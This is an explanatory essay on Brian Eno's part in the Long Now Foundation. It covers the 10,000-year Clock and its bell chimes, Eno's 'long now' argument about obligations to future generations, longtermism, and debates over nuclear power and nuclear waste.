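# Brian Eno, the Long Now Foundation and long-term thinking about technology

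## What is the Long Now Foundation, and what did Brian Eno contribute to it?

The Long Now Foundation is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that encourages people to think in centuries and millennia. Its best-known project is the Clock of the Long Now, a mechanical clock meant to run for 10,000 years. Engineers are still assembling it inside a mountain in west Texas. The Foundation also hosts public talks, keeps an archive of human languages (the Rosetta Project) and runs Long Bets, a register of wagers about the future.

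Three people are credited as co-founders. Brian Eno is an English musician, producer and visual artist who played in Roxy Music in the early 1970s, gave ambient music its name and produced records for Talking Heads, U2 and Coldplay. Stewart Brand created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a do-it-yourself handbook of the American counterculture, in 1968. Danny Hillis is a computer engineer who built the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with about 64,000 processors working in parallel, in the 1980s. Hillis designed the Clock and Brand set up the organisation around it. Eno's contribution is harder to specify, partly because he has played it down.

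### The founding

When Hillis was a child, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000. Thirty years later they were still talking about it, and he complained that the future had been "shrinking by one year per year for my entire life". In response, he proposed a mechanical clock on the scale of Stonehenge that would tick once a year, bong once a century and send out a cuckoo every thousand years. Accounts differ on when he first had the idea. The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti, in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*, puts it in 1986, while the journalist Tim Cornwell dated its first airing to 1993.

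The Long Now Foundation's own timeline gives a firmer chronology from 1994, when Hillis started an email conversation among friends about a "Millennium Clock". Brand replied that if such a clock could catch people's attention, there should be an institution to hold it, something like a library that stored important information for just as long. Eno suggested calling the clock the Clock of the Long Now, using a phrase he had coined for himself in New York in the late 1970s. In a 1995 essay on the clock in *Wired*, Hillis wrote that Eno "felt it should have a name, so he gave it one". The Foundation repeats the line in its notes to *The Long Now, now* (2014), a talk by Hillis and Eno.

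Brand incorporated the non-profit in 1996 under the name Clock/Library. The friends from the email conversation became its board, which first met in Sausalito, California. In 1997, the year of the board's second meeting, the organisation became the Long Now Foundation. By then, Eno's phrase had been used for the Clock for about three years.

The Foundation writes years with five digits, such as 01994 and 01996. Brand explained on its website in 2002 that the extra zero prevents a "deca-millennium bug" due in about 8,000 years. This is a joke about the Year 2000 problem, in which computers that stored only the last two digits of a year could not tell 2000 from 1900. The zero also reminds anyone who reads a date of the 10,000-year scale.

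Accounts of Eno's role in founding the Long Now Foundation vary. The Foundation now describes itself as the creation of Brand, Hillis and Eno. But in *The Long Now*, the Foundation's first seminar, Eno (2003) said he did not want "to give the impression that I started the whole thing", and described a group of people who had arrived at the same concern from different directions. When the Foundation announced the talk, it credited him with naming both the Clock and the organisation, but called him a "founding board member".

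Earlier descriptions support his account. In *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview given while the first prototype was being built, Brand (1998) called Hillis "the real conceiver of the project" and Eno "one of our board members". Brand named nine people on the original board, among them Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the technology investor Esther Dyson and the futurist Peter Schwartz. Nobody calls Schwartz a co-founder, though he supplied the figure of 10,000 years, which is about as important to the project as its name. Scientific American at one point described Brand and Hillis as the Foundation's co-chairs and did not include Eno. Calling Eno a co-founder seems fair if it means that he took part from the first emails and sat on the first board, but it misleads if it suggests that he had the idea of the Clock or organised the people who would build it.

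Eno, who named the Clock, is still on the Long Now Foundation's board. Its board page lists nine directors, including Brand and Eno as co-founders and Mick Costigan as chair. Hillis, the third co-founder and the Clock's inventor, is not among them. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Long Now Foundation* lists the same nine directors as of February 2026 and places Hillis among the emeritus members.

### The Clock

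Schwartz proposed ten thousand years because that is roughly how long ago the glaciers retreated and people in the Middle East took up farming, which led to towns and then to cities. Brand thought it was natural to look equally far forward. Hillis had a similar reason, according to Discover's *Time Machine*: surviving pot fragments show that technology is at least that old. Eno said people should act as though they were in the middle of a twenty-thousand-year cycle.

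Alexander Rose, the Foundation's first employee and later its executive director, told Heaney in 2013 why the group chose 10,000 years rather than a longer span (*Interview with Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation*). Over millions or billions of years, human action looks too trivial to bother with, but Rose thought people could still act with 10,000 years in mind, which is 400 generations at 25 years each. Eno said only that humans might be around in the year 12,000, and the timescale is not a forecast that they will be.

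In his 2003 talk, Eno listed five principles behind the design. The first is longevity, meaning that the Clock must last and still tell the right time at the end. Burke (2026), in *Constructing the Clock of the Long Now*, an article for Engineers Australia's magazine, explains that this requires titanium, marine-grade stainless steel, ceramics, quartz and sapphire. Some parts move so slowly that touching metal surfaces could fuse, so the engineers use ceramic bearings. Oil and grease would evaporate or collect grit over the centuries, so the mechanism runs without lubricant.

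Maintainability means that people who found the Clock after our whole way of making things had disappeared could still get it working. The builders aim to make it repairable with Bronze Age technology. Rose pointed out that great size helps, because large parts need less precision and a smith could cast them in sand. Transparency means that any reasonably intelligent visitor can see how the Clock works by looking at it. That rules out electronics, since somebody who came across a blank screen might not realise it was a clock.

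Evolvability means that later people can improve the Clock with better ideas than its designers had. Eno said, "We shouldn't regard this as definitive." For the same reason, Hillis says in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (February 2024) that he doubts the Clock will ever be complete. He compares it to the Sphinx, which Egyptians kept adding to for thousands of years. The last principle, scalability, is that the same design should work both on a table top and at the size of a monument.

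The first prototype stood about eight feet tall. Ordinary clocks keep time through the ratios between their gears, and Brand worried that the gears would wear down over centuries and the ratios would change. Hillis replaced the gears with a mechanical binary adder, in effect a slow digital computer without electricity. Each part of the adder is in one of two positions, so a little wear does not change the sum. With 32 binary digits, it is precise to one day in 20,000 years, and the noon sun corrects any remaining drift. Hillis and Rose finished the prototype moments before midnight on 31 December 1999, and it went on display at the Science Museum in London the following year.

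The Texas clock is far bigger. Its mechanism hangs in a shaft 500 feet deep, and the difference in temperature between day and night keeps it running. Around the summer solstice, a sunbeam falls down the shaft, heats a trigger and resets the clock to solar time. The dials in the chamber show the date and time of the previous visit until new visitors wind the mechanism by hand to bring them up to the present.

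### Ten bells

Winding the Clock also makes it chime. Besides a name, Eno contributed an idea for these chimes. According to the bell-maker Anton Hasell, in *Australian Bell invents the difference tone bell design for the 10,000-Year clock*, Hillis asked Eno for help with the bells in 1999. In *January 07003*, an album of bell studies with long printed notes, Eno turned to English change ringing. Since the seventeenth century, ringers in English churches have tried to sound a set of tuned bells in every possible order, or "change", without repeating one.

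With three bells, any of the three can ring first, either of the remaining two can ring second, and the last place goes to whichever is left. That makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, which mathematicians write as 3! and call "three factorial". The number climbs fast. Four bells give 24 orders, six give 720 and eight give 40,320 (Eno's notes have 40,240, a slip). For ten bells:

10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 3,628,800

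Eno noticed that 10,000 years contain almost as many days as there are orders in which the bells can ring. The average calendar year, including leap years, has 365.2425 days, so 10,000 years contain 3,652,425 days, which is 23,625 more than the number of orders. A clock that rang a new order every day would use them all in about 9,935 years and then have to repeat itself. The gap is well under one per cent, and Eno called the match a "near-coincidence".

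In his 2003 talk, Eno described 10! as the number of "combinations" of ten things. The correct term is "permutations", which he had used in his album notes, written some months earlier. Order does not matter in a combination, so there is only one way to choose ten bells out of ten.

Eno did not know how to generate the series, so he wrote to Hillis, who replied that he could supply an algorithm for generating all the possible algorithms for the job. Eno settled for one, which adds the bells one at a time. It starts with bell 1. Bell 2 can go before or after it, which gives two choices. Bell 3 can go before, between or after those two, which gives three, and so on up to bell 10, which has ten. Multiplying the choices gives 10! again.

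In the machine each bell has a wheel with as many positions as that bell has places, and the wheels count through all their settings like the dials of an odometer. A second wheel for each bell keeps track of how many bells have already rung, so that the machine can turn the settings into an actual sequence. With three bells, if the third wheel moves every day and the second moves whenever the third has gone round, the whole cycle takes six days:

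| Day | Bell 2 goes | Bell 3 goes | Order rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before bell 1 | in front | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | before bell 1 | between | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | before bell 1 | behind | 2, 1, 3 |
| 4 | after bell 1 | in front | 3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | after bell 1 | between | 1, 3, 2 |
| 6 | after bell 1 | behind | 1, 2, 3 |

The table can also be read backwards, which was the part Eno cared about. Someone who hears 2, 3, 1 and knows the rule can tell that it is day 2. With ten bells, the order identifies one day in 3,628,800, so the chime doubles as a calendar. The rule also let Eno work out what the bells should play in January 7003, about halfway through the Clock's life, and he recorded that month on the album. He used synthesised bells, including some that no foundry could cast.

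The Clock as built may not quite keep to this plan. Rose said in 2013 that the bells would ring only when people came to wind them. Hillis wrote in 2024 that they ring in a different order "each time they are played", and that if nobody visits for a long time, surplus energy will eventually ring them. His wording leaves unclear whether the order changes every calendar day or only when the bells ring. If it changes every day, Eno's calendar still works. If it changes only when the bells ring, the supply of changes will last far beyond 10,000 years, but a listener can no longer work out the date from them.

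The Long Now Foundation's *Clock Chime Mechanism* attributes the chime generator's algorithm to Hillis, so Burke gives Eno too much credit by saying he developed the generator. The builders implemented the algorithm in a train of star-shaped plates called Geneva wheels, which turn continuous rotation into separate steps. In an interview for Web of Stories, Hillis credits Eno with noticing the match between bells and days. Eno also introduced Hillis to Hasell, who worked with him on a new kind of bell. Early in the excavation, Eno visited the Texas site to test its natural resonances.

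### Money and delays

Hillis says the Foundation has never used its own funds to build the clocks, and that it doesn't own or maintain them, apart from what it displays at its bar and museum in San Francisco. Jacqui Safra paid for the first prototype, and Nathan Myhrvold paid for the second, a model of the planets' motions. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is paying for the full-size Clock and provided the mountain.

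The Foundation originally planned to build the clock in Nevada, where it bought 180 acres of mountain top in 1999, after a practice run in Texas. Hillis says that as the builders learned what underground work in a remote mountain involved, the practice clock had to meet such high standards that it became the real one. Ialenti writes that the site moved to Texas after Bezos announced his gift in 2011, but the Foundation's timeline lists drilling there in May 2009 and construction from 2010.

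Bezos told *Wired* in June 2011 that he would put $42 million into the Clock. Snopes traced the figure through press reports up to December 2023 and found that nobody had updated it. Burke, also citing *Wired*, gives $57 million, which may be the same sum in Australian dollars. The true cost is probably higher than the 2011 figure, though that is a guess. Hillis says only that it came to "a lot more than I originally guessed", that hollowing out the mountain cost more than the Clock, and that the final total is unknown. His team had to invent a robot to cut a spiral staircase into the rock.

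The schedule has slipped too. Installation of the mechanism began in 2018, when GeekWire reported that Rose expected about another year of that work and a year of commissioning before the first visitors. Rose declined to give Vice a completion date or a total cost. In February 2024 Hillis expected the Clock to be "fully operational in the next few years". In May 2026 Burke described engineers still at work on it, and the Long Now Foundation's page on the Clock describes it as "still being assembled". There is also no settled arrangement for public visits. Rose said in 2013 that the Clock had been for visitors from the beginning. Eleven years later Hillis reported an "understanding" about visits, with the details still to come.

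### A rich man's folly?

Some people thought the Clock was pointless well before Bezos funded it. Hillis told *Discover* that many considered it "nonsense, a waste of time", and Cornwell suspected that it would be hard to take seriously without the eminent people behind it. Bezos's involvement gave critics a sharper argument, which Ialenti summarises. In 2012 the philosopher Michelle Bastian called the Clock a distraction from the other clock Bezos was building, which governs Amazon's warehouses and one-click orders. In a 2020 *Wired* article, the political scientist David Karpf called it a "Gilded Age distraction" and art by and for the ultra-rich. The critics object that the money could have gone into slowing climate change, and that Bezos made his fortune from the hurry the Clock is supposed to counteract.

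Eno made his best-known defence of the Clock in 2003, before this dispute and years before the Texas project. He granted that the world did not need another clock and said people might well wonder how "reasonably intelligent people" could spend their time on "such a daft project", a question he welcomed. He argued that anyone who objects that two dark ages and four earthquakes might come before the Clock runs down has already started to think about the next 10,000 years, which is the Clock's purpose. Rose used the same argument in 2013 to answer the charge that the Clock wastes resources, and members of the Foundation gave Ialenti a version of it around a campfire in Nevada, calling the Clock a "piece of theater".

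This works quite well as an answer to the question Eno had in mind, but much less well as a reply to Bastian and Karpf. It counts every reaction as a success, even a hostile one, so no reaction could ever show that the project had failed. And a reader whom the Clock prompts to think about warehouse shifts is thinking about this year, not the distant future. Ialenti's own defence addresses the complaint about money more directly. He observes that *The Smurfs 2* had a budget of $105 million, and that people still find the pyramids and cathedrals fascinating despite the privilege of those who built them. This shows that the Clock is fairly cheap for a monument, but not that a monument changes how anyone behaves. Hillis has only anecdotes to offer on that point, such as people telling him that they had never taken 10,000 years seriously before, and the Clock beginning to appear in children's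 books.

He also concedes that much of the effect comes from just hearing the story, and that many people who have heard it assume there is no actual clock. For them, the whole effect came from the 1994 story, and the excavation added nothing. Hillis believes the story carries more weight once people learn that the clock is real. This is plausible, and the case for spending the money rests mostly on it, but visitors cannot test it until the Clock is running.

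## What does "the long now" mean, and does it show that we owe something to future generations?

In 1978, when Eno was new to New York, a rich friend invited him to a housewarming party. His taxi took him down increasingly dark, potholed streets to an industrial building with two drunks slumped on the steps. On the top floor was a loft that had cost millions of dollars. When he asked the hostess whether she liked living there, she said it was the best place she had ever lived. *The Big Here and Long Now*, Eno's essay from around the turn of the millennium, includes a further exchange in which he asked about the neighbourhood and she laughed that it was "outside". In his 2003 talk, he left this exchange out and inferred for himself that her idea of home ended at her walls.

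He named this attitude the "small here". He soon noticed that the young artists he knew treated time similarly. They had come to the city to make their fortunes and felt no attachment to it, and their sense of the present ran "from about the beginning of last week to the end of next week". If he asked what they were working on, they described that morning's work. He called this the "short now". The Long Now Foundation quotes his notebook from that December, in which he wrote that he wanted "to be living in a Big Here and a Long Now".

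A small here is a sense of home that stops at one's own front door. A big here extends further and brings some responsibility for what is outside. Eno first meant the surrounding neighbourhood, but by the time of the essay he was using the phrase for concern about people on other continents, and the Foundation's web page on *the big here* defines "here" as the whole Earth. A short now reaches only days or weeks into the past and future, while a long now includes much of both. Eno's definition treats the length of now as a matter of degree and sets no figure for it. The figure of 10,000 years came later, with the Clock.

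Eno applied the terms "the long now" and "the big here" to music before he applied them to ethics. Ballroom Marfa's *Brian Eno on the long now, the big here and music* (2013) quotes him from a 1989 documentary, in which he explained that he had wanted music whose edges the listener could not find. He said that, apart from their use in music, the two ideas "just sat there for a long time".

### The argument

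Eno's essay turns the long now into a moral argument. He doesn't number his premises, but they run roughly like this:

1. People have more technical power than ever before, and can cause changes that will last for centuries.
2. Companies, politicians and the media nevertheless work to shorter and shorter nows.
3. Societies have widened their moral concern before, to enslaved people, children working in mines, women and strangers abroad.
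4. Our descendants will be as real as those strangers, and will live in the world we are now building.
5. So people can and should reach a state of mind in which disregarding their descendants seems "gauche, uncivilised".

The premise about power is hard to dispute, but the one about institutions is weaker. Eno points to the next shareholders' meeting and the next election. Both are old institutions, so they are evidence that horizons are short, but not that they are shrinking. In 2003 Eno also said that Geoff Mulgan, an adviser to Tony Blair, had told him the British government was quietly trying out new social projects in remote cities and dared not mention them for fear of the press. Some politicians may therefore plan further ahead than they admit. Still, the argument requires only the more modest claim that horizons are too short for the power people now have.

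The word "should" in the conclusion needs more support. Eno makes it conditional on our *wanting* to contribute to a tenable future, which gives no reason to somebody who doesn't. The history of abolition shows that moral concern can widen, but not that it ought to widen to any particular group. For that, Eno needs the claim that descendants are as real as distant strangers, which seems sound. If living in another country doesn't make someone's suffering matter less, it is hard to see why being born in another century would.

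### What art is supposed to do

Eno thinks the change has to begin in the imagination. When Martin Luther King said "I have a dream", he invited other people to dream it too. Once enough people share a dream, they compare the present with it and start to behave as if the better world were already arriving. Artists can help, because since the early twentieth century many have moved from making finished objects to making processes. Eno's examples include Walter De Maria's *Lightning Field*, a grid of metal poles that attracts lightning, and Jem Finer's *Longplayer*, a piece of music that lasts a thousand years. Through art people can rehearse being "another kind of person with other kinds of values". The Clock is meant to work this way too, as an icon like the photographs of Earth from space.

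Eno's summary, that imagining something "makes it real", is too strong. King's followers also marched, went to jail and pressed Congress for legislation. Eno also doesn't name an artwork that has led anyone to plan further ahead. But imagination has a particular role in his argument, because the future generations he wants us to care about cannot make their own case.

### People who cannot speak for themselves

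Eno writes that slavery ended because it "just stopped feeling right", perhaps partly because of the glory of the slaves' music. His explanation leaves out most of what enslaved people did. They escaped, published accounts of their lives and revolted, successfully in Haiti. Women organised for the vote. Future people can do none of this. The closest match among Eno's examples is children in the mines, who depended on adults to change the law, but even they could tell a visiting inspector what the work was like.

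*Intergenerational Justice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a permanent asymmetry of power between generations. We can damage the lives of people born in 2300, but they can't affect ours. Whether that deprives them of rights depends on what rights are for. On the "will theory", a right is something its holder can choose to enforce or waive, so people who don't yet exist can hold no rights against us. On the "interest theory", a right protects its holder's interests, whether or not she can enforce it. The entry replies to sceptics that future people will have rights when they exist, and that we can act now in ways that will violate them. For example, setting a bomb with a 200-year fuse would violate the rights of the people it harmed.

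The interest theory looks more plausible, since the will theory also has trouble explaining how babies can have rights. If so, we still have an obligation to future people even though they can't speak for themselves. But that inability is a reason to doubt Eno's optimism. People widened their concern in the past partly because those they had excluded demanded it, and future people can't.

### The trenches

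In the 2003 talk, Eno gave a different kind of reason, based on self-interest. He recommended the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who studied how selfish players come to cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod uses a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

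Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* that the players will meet again, and that either of them will answer a defection by defecting for ever. Someone who always cooperates expects 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − *w*). Someone who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation pays at least as well if:

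3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means *w* ≥ ½

So with these payoffs, cooperation can hold if the chance of another meeting is at least one in two. Axelrod calls this the shadow of the future. Between people whose lives never overlap, *w* is zero. Our distant descendants cannot reward us for leaving them clean water or punish us for poisoning it. Eno suggests that long-term thinking will lead people to build cooperative relationships. That makes good sense for neighbours, companies and governments that expect to deal with one another for decades, but it gives no one a selfish reason to care about the year 2300.

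Eno's favourite example was the Western Front, where British and German soldiers who faced each other for weeks stopped trying to kill each other. He said the commanders ended these truces by rotating the troops. But according to Axelrod's chapter on the trenches in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, battalions already changed places about every eight days, and the truces survived because the outgoing soldiers explained the arrangement to the new ones. He says the truces were destroyed by a policy of raids on enemy trenches, which soldiers could not fake because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties.

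Each battalion passed a rule of restraint to the next, much as parents might to children. This handover does little to support Eno's case, though, because every incoming battalion still faced an enemy who could shoot back.

Philosophers have tried to save reciprocity by making it indirect. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* describes the basic idea as A giving to B, and B then giving "back" to C. We inherited roads, vaccines and languages from people to whom we can give nothing in return, so we owe something to those who come next. This argument appeals to fairness, but a generation that passes nothing on suffers no penalty. It is also unclear what a generation owes if it inherited mostly damage. Gentile (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, finds the link between reciprocity and intergenerational justice more contested than people commonly assume.

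Eno came close to this difficulty himself. In his essay he asked whether we can "shame ourselves" into consideration for our descendants, but about three years later he told his audience that honour and shame "only operate where there are continued interactions between the same people". The two remarks are consistent only if we feel the shame in front of living people. That may be enough for a norm of caring about descendants to spread. People who drop litter in a park get disapproving looks from other visitors, and "gauche" describes how one appears to one's contemporaries. But this would explain how people come to obey the norm rather than why it is right.

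### Whose lives would be better?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised another difficulty. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, or perhaps a second later, somebody else would have been born. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so over time they change who exists. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies.

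*The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Parfit's best-known case. A community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse. But if the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been conceived, and the people who live in the bad period would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the community has not made any of them worse off. And if an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, it seems to follow that the community did nothing wrong.

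Hardly anyone accepts this. Many philosophers reject the idea that a wrong needs a victim, and judge outcomes by how well people's lives go, whoever those people turn out to be. But if all that matters is total well-being, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Others hold that we can harm people by bringing them into existence with lives below some decent standard, even if they had no better alternative.

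The non-identity problem weakens Eno's comparison with slavery, because enslaved people already existed and freedom made those same people better off. It also makes empathy a less reliable guide, since we usually empathize with particular individuals, and there is no particular individual in 2300 whom conservation would rescue. But much of what Eno says doesn't depend on particular victims. In 2003 he remarked that it is hard to imagine a future world that would be better for having less fresh water, a comparison that doesn't depend on whether the same people live in both worlds. The non-identity problem therefore rules out one explanation of our obligation to future generations, that we would make our descendants worse off than they would otherwise have been, but anyone who accepts a different explanation can still accept the obligation.

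### The Realist, the Pessimist, Dr Pangloss and the Designer

In his talk, Eno acted out four stock responses to long-term thinking and admitted he had given some of them himself. The Realist asks whether Eno can make any predictions. Eno answered "Of course not," because prediction isn't the aim. The Pessimist thinks there is no point in worrying about the future because there won't be one. Eno said he often felt this way, but if the Pessimist is wrong, it would have been a good idea to do something. Dr Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, expects everything to work out and sees no reason to interfere. The Designer believes he can work out what the future should be like and build it.

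According to Eno, all four miss the point, which is to encourage "a habit of thought". His reply to the Pessimist is the best, since it works even if the Pessimist is probably right. In the talk, Eno offered Dr Pangloss little answer beyond some sympathy. The essay is firmer, and says there is "no reason to believe" that things will keep getting better. Eno told the Realist that habits of thought have outcomes, but that the Foundation doesn't particularly predict them either. This leaves a gap, because without at least a rough prediction, nobody could tell whether the habit does any good. Eno does rely on some predictions, such as that people will go on needing water.

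An audience member asked whether it was "effete" to focus on the future when so much needed doing now. Eno agreed that he should have dealt with this better. He replied that thinking about the future helps us attend to the present more productively, because we follow the consequences of what we do. That is true of attention, but money spent on the Clock can't also be spent on present needs. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so the $42 million that Bezos promised for the Clock could have saved around 10,000 people.

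### The oaks of New College

Someone else asked for a historical example of long-term thinking, and Eno described the great oak beams in the hall of New College, Oxford. He said the beams had begun to fail about twenty years earlier, and the head gardener revealed that the founders had planted a grove of oaks to replace them, five hundred years in advance. Eno doubted that anybody was doing anything like that now.

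The story is false. *The beams in the roof of New College, Oxford*, by Muffett, reproduces the college's own account, which came from its archivist. Students reported in 1859 that the roof needed repair, and in 1862 a senior fellow had the largest oaks on two Buckinghamshire estates felled for new beams. The college had owned those woods only since 1441, about sixty years after its foundation, and no one had kept the trees for the hall. The beams being replaced weren't the founders' either, because the roof had already been renewed in 1786, according to British History Online's *New College*. In 2008, after David Cameron used the story in a party conference speech, the student newspaper Cherwell reported that the archivist, Jennifer Thorp, called it a "myth".

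The foresters' actual practice is arguably a better example. They grew oaks among hazel and ash, cut the smaller trees for poles every 20 to 25 years, and left the oaks for 150 years or more until somebody needed large timber, without having to know what it would be for. Eno also had a sounder example of his own, a landscape garden by Capability Brown that was reaching its best some 230 years after its owners paid for trees they would never see fully grown.

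### A habit or a calculation?

Longtermism is the best-known philosophical case of the past two decades for caring about the distant future. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection, defines it broadly as the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill go further and argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

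Their time span is much longer than Eno's. They define the far future as everything after roughly the next century, with no end point. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. The Clock would run for about five per cent of that time. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years.

Eno declines to calculate, but Greaves and MacAskill work out expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They put the risk that a pandemic will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by one per cent. Each $100 then lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.8 in 10¹⁶. Their main estimate is that 10²⁴ people or other sentient beings are still to come, so the expected gain from each $100 is about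 200 million lives. The same $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives in the near future.

Because so much depends on the number of future lives, they repeat the sums with much lower estimates. The table shows the expected gain, in lives, from each $100:

| Spending on | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
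| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest estimate of the future population, spending on asteroid or pandemic prevention does less good than spending the same amount on mosquito nets. Only AI safety does more, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for that figure. Anyone who distrusts both the enormous population estimates and the guess about AI can therefore care about the future without accepting that it should dominate today's spending.

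Greaves and MacAskill also respond to uncertainty differently from Eno. Eno told his audience that how a process begins is only very weakly linked to how it ends, so long-term plans must be able to change. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions, states of the world that would last for a very long time once reached. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again.

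Greaves and MacAskill also ask for more than Eno does. They want money to go to asteroid detection, biosecurity, AI safety and research into what else might help, or to be saved in a fund until better opportunities arise. In *The moral case for long-term thinking* (2021), MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley argue that we are "morally required" to make such efforts, since the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small. Eno asks for "some sort of consideration". The nearest he came to a programme in 2003 was an idea for a book of 250 projects for a better world, from cheaper desalination to helping old people in the neighbourhood. His view is easier to accept, partly because it commits nobody to much. It gives no guidance on how much a government should spend on people living in 2300, or what it should give up to do so.

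### Putting future people into law

A habit of long-term thinking may also not last without institutions to support it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for weighing very long-term effects may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Arriaga (2015), in *To Giles Fraser*, uses Eno's phrase "increasingly short nows" to describe electoral politics and proposes a "Long Now Citizens' Assembly". Randomly chosen citizens would meet every ten years to set a long-term direction for their country or city, subject to a referendum.

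In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise and review these bodies but cannot overrule them. Supporters of the Act often cite the M4 relief road, a motorway scheme near Newport that the commissioner opposed. A planning inspector recommended the scheme, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019. His first reason was the cost, although he added that he would have refused on environmental grounds even if the money had been available. The Act may have strengthened the environmental reason, but nobody can say whether the road would have gone ahead without the Act.

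The Act has less force in court. When opponents of a school closure in Neath Port Talbot relied on it, a High Court judge held that it set only a general, aspirational target, which individuals could not enforce.

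## How does the long view judge risky technologies?

In 2013 Artangel, the arts organisation that commissioned *Longplayer*, began publishing a chain of letters about long-term thinking. Eno wrote to Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare and extreme events. Taleb wrote to Brand, who wrote to Esther Dyson, who wrote to the former diplomat Carne Ross. Eno, Brand and Dyson all sat on the Long Now Foundation's board, and Taleb said he had picked Brand because of the foundation's mission. They all wanted people to take the distant future more seriously, but they disagreed about what that implied. Eno defended nuclear power, and Brand supported both nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Taleb would accept nuclear power only in small quantities and rejected genetically modified crops altogether.

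### Fukushima and coal

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Eno's letter, on the Longplayer website, uses the public reaction as an example of short-term thinking. He wrote that the accident had caused no radiation-related deaths and would probably never show up in cancer statistics, but that journalists had made its name a synonym for catastrophe and most green groups had let them. As a result, he wrote, Germany was closing its reactors and Japan would probably return to coal. He argued that renewables could not fill the gap, "not now and probably not for decades". He concluded that the real catastrophe of Fukushima would be the extra carbon dioxide.

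Eno was nearly right about the deaths. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation and expected no discernible rise in cancers. But a count of radiation deaths leaves out the more than 2,000 deaths that Fukushima prefecture has recorded from the strain of the disaster and the displacement that followed. Eno could fairly blame some of these on exaggerated fear of radiation, but people had to leave because the reactors had failed.

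His forecast about coal was less accurate. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, yet its coal-fired generation roughly halved between 2013 and 2023 as wind and solar power grew. It would probably have fallen further if Germany had closed coal plants first, so Eno had a point about the decision, but he was wrong about how soon renewables could make a difference. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015.

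Stephen Bosch, a reader who commented on the letter, could not understand how an advocate of long-term thinking could support nuclear power so unreservedly when the worst accidents might contaminate whole regions for centuries. He and Eno were both thinking about people not yet born. Contaminated soil and a hotter climate would both harm those people. Judging which is the bigger danger requires estimates of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, which long-term thinking alone does not provide.

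### A hundred years at a time

Eno's other example was nuclear waste. In February 2002, members of the Foundation's board had visited Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury the country's waste. The Long Now Foundation's *Yucca Mt* records that Eno travelled with them but could not go in because he was British. The visitors saw more than five miles of tunnels and alcoves, and an experiment on how heat from the waste would affect the rock. Engineers would bore another sixty miles if the project went ahead. The Foundation put the cost of the research so far at $8 billion, half the figure Eno gave the following year.

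The research was meant to prove that the site would be safe for 10,000 years, which is also the intended life of the Clock. Eno said he had no part in the Foundation's advice, but he told his 2003 audience that his colleagues there considered this the wrong timescale, because nobody could make a safe judgement over such a period. They thought it would be better to build something that worked for perhaps a hundred years and then reconsider. Eno also objected to the Three Gorges Dam in China because it would be hard to undo.

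By 2013 the government had abandoned Yucca Mountain for political reasons, and Eno thought this might be just as well. He called the design "robust", meaning that its engineers had hardened it against every threat they could conceive of, but it could not adapt to any others. Meanwhile the power companies kept their waste in huge drums beside the reactors. Eno preferred this supposedly temporary arrangement because people could still get at the waste if somebody thought of a better way to store or recycle it. Each of the dozens of sites was also an experiment, and the better ones could win out. He borrowed Taleb's word "antifragile", for things that gain from shocks and errors, but his main concern was evolvability, which he had also wanted in the Clock.

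A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a long horizon can favour a short commitment. Suppose that burying the waste permanently costs 100, and that keeping it in drums for a century costs 30. During that century there is a probability *p* that engineers will find a better method costing 40. If they don't, our descendants bury the waste for 100 after all. The expected cost of waiting is:

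30 + 40*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 130 − 60*p*

Waiting is cheaper than burial if *p* is more than one half. The further ahead people look, the more chances someone has to find a better idea, and the less sensible it seems to rule out all those chances now.

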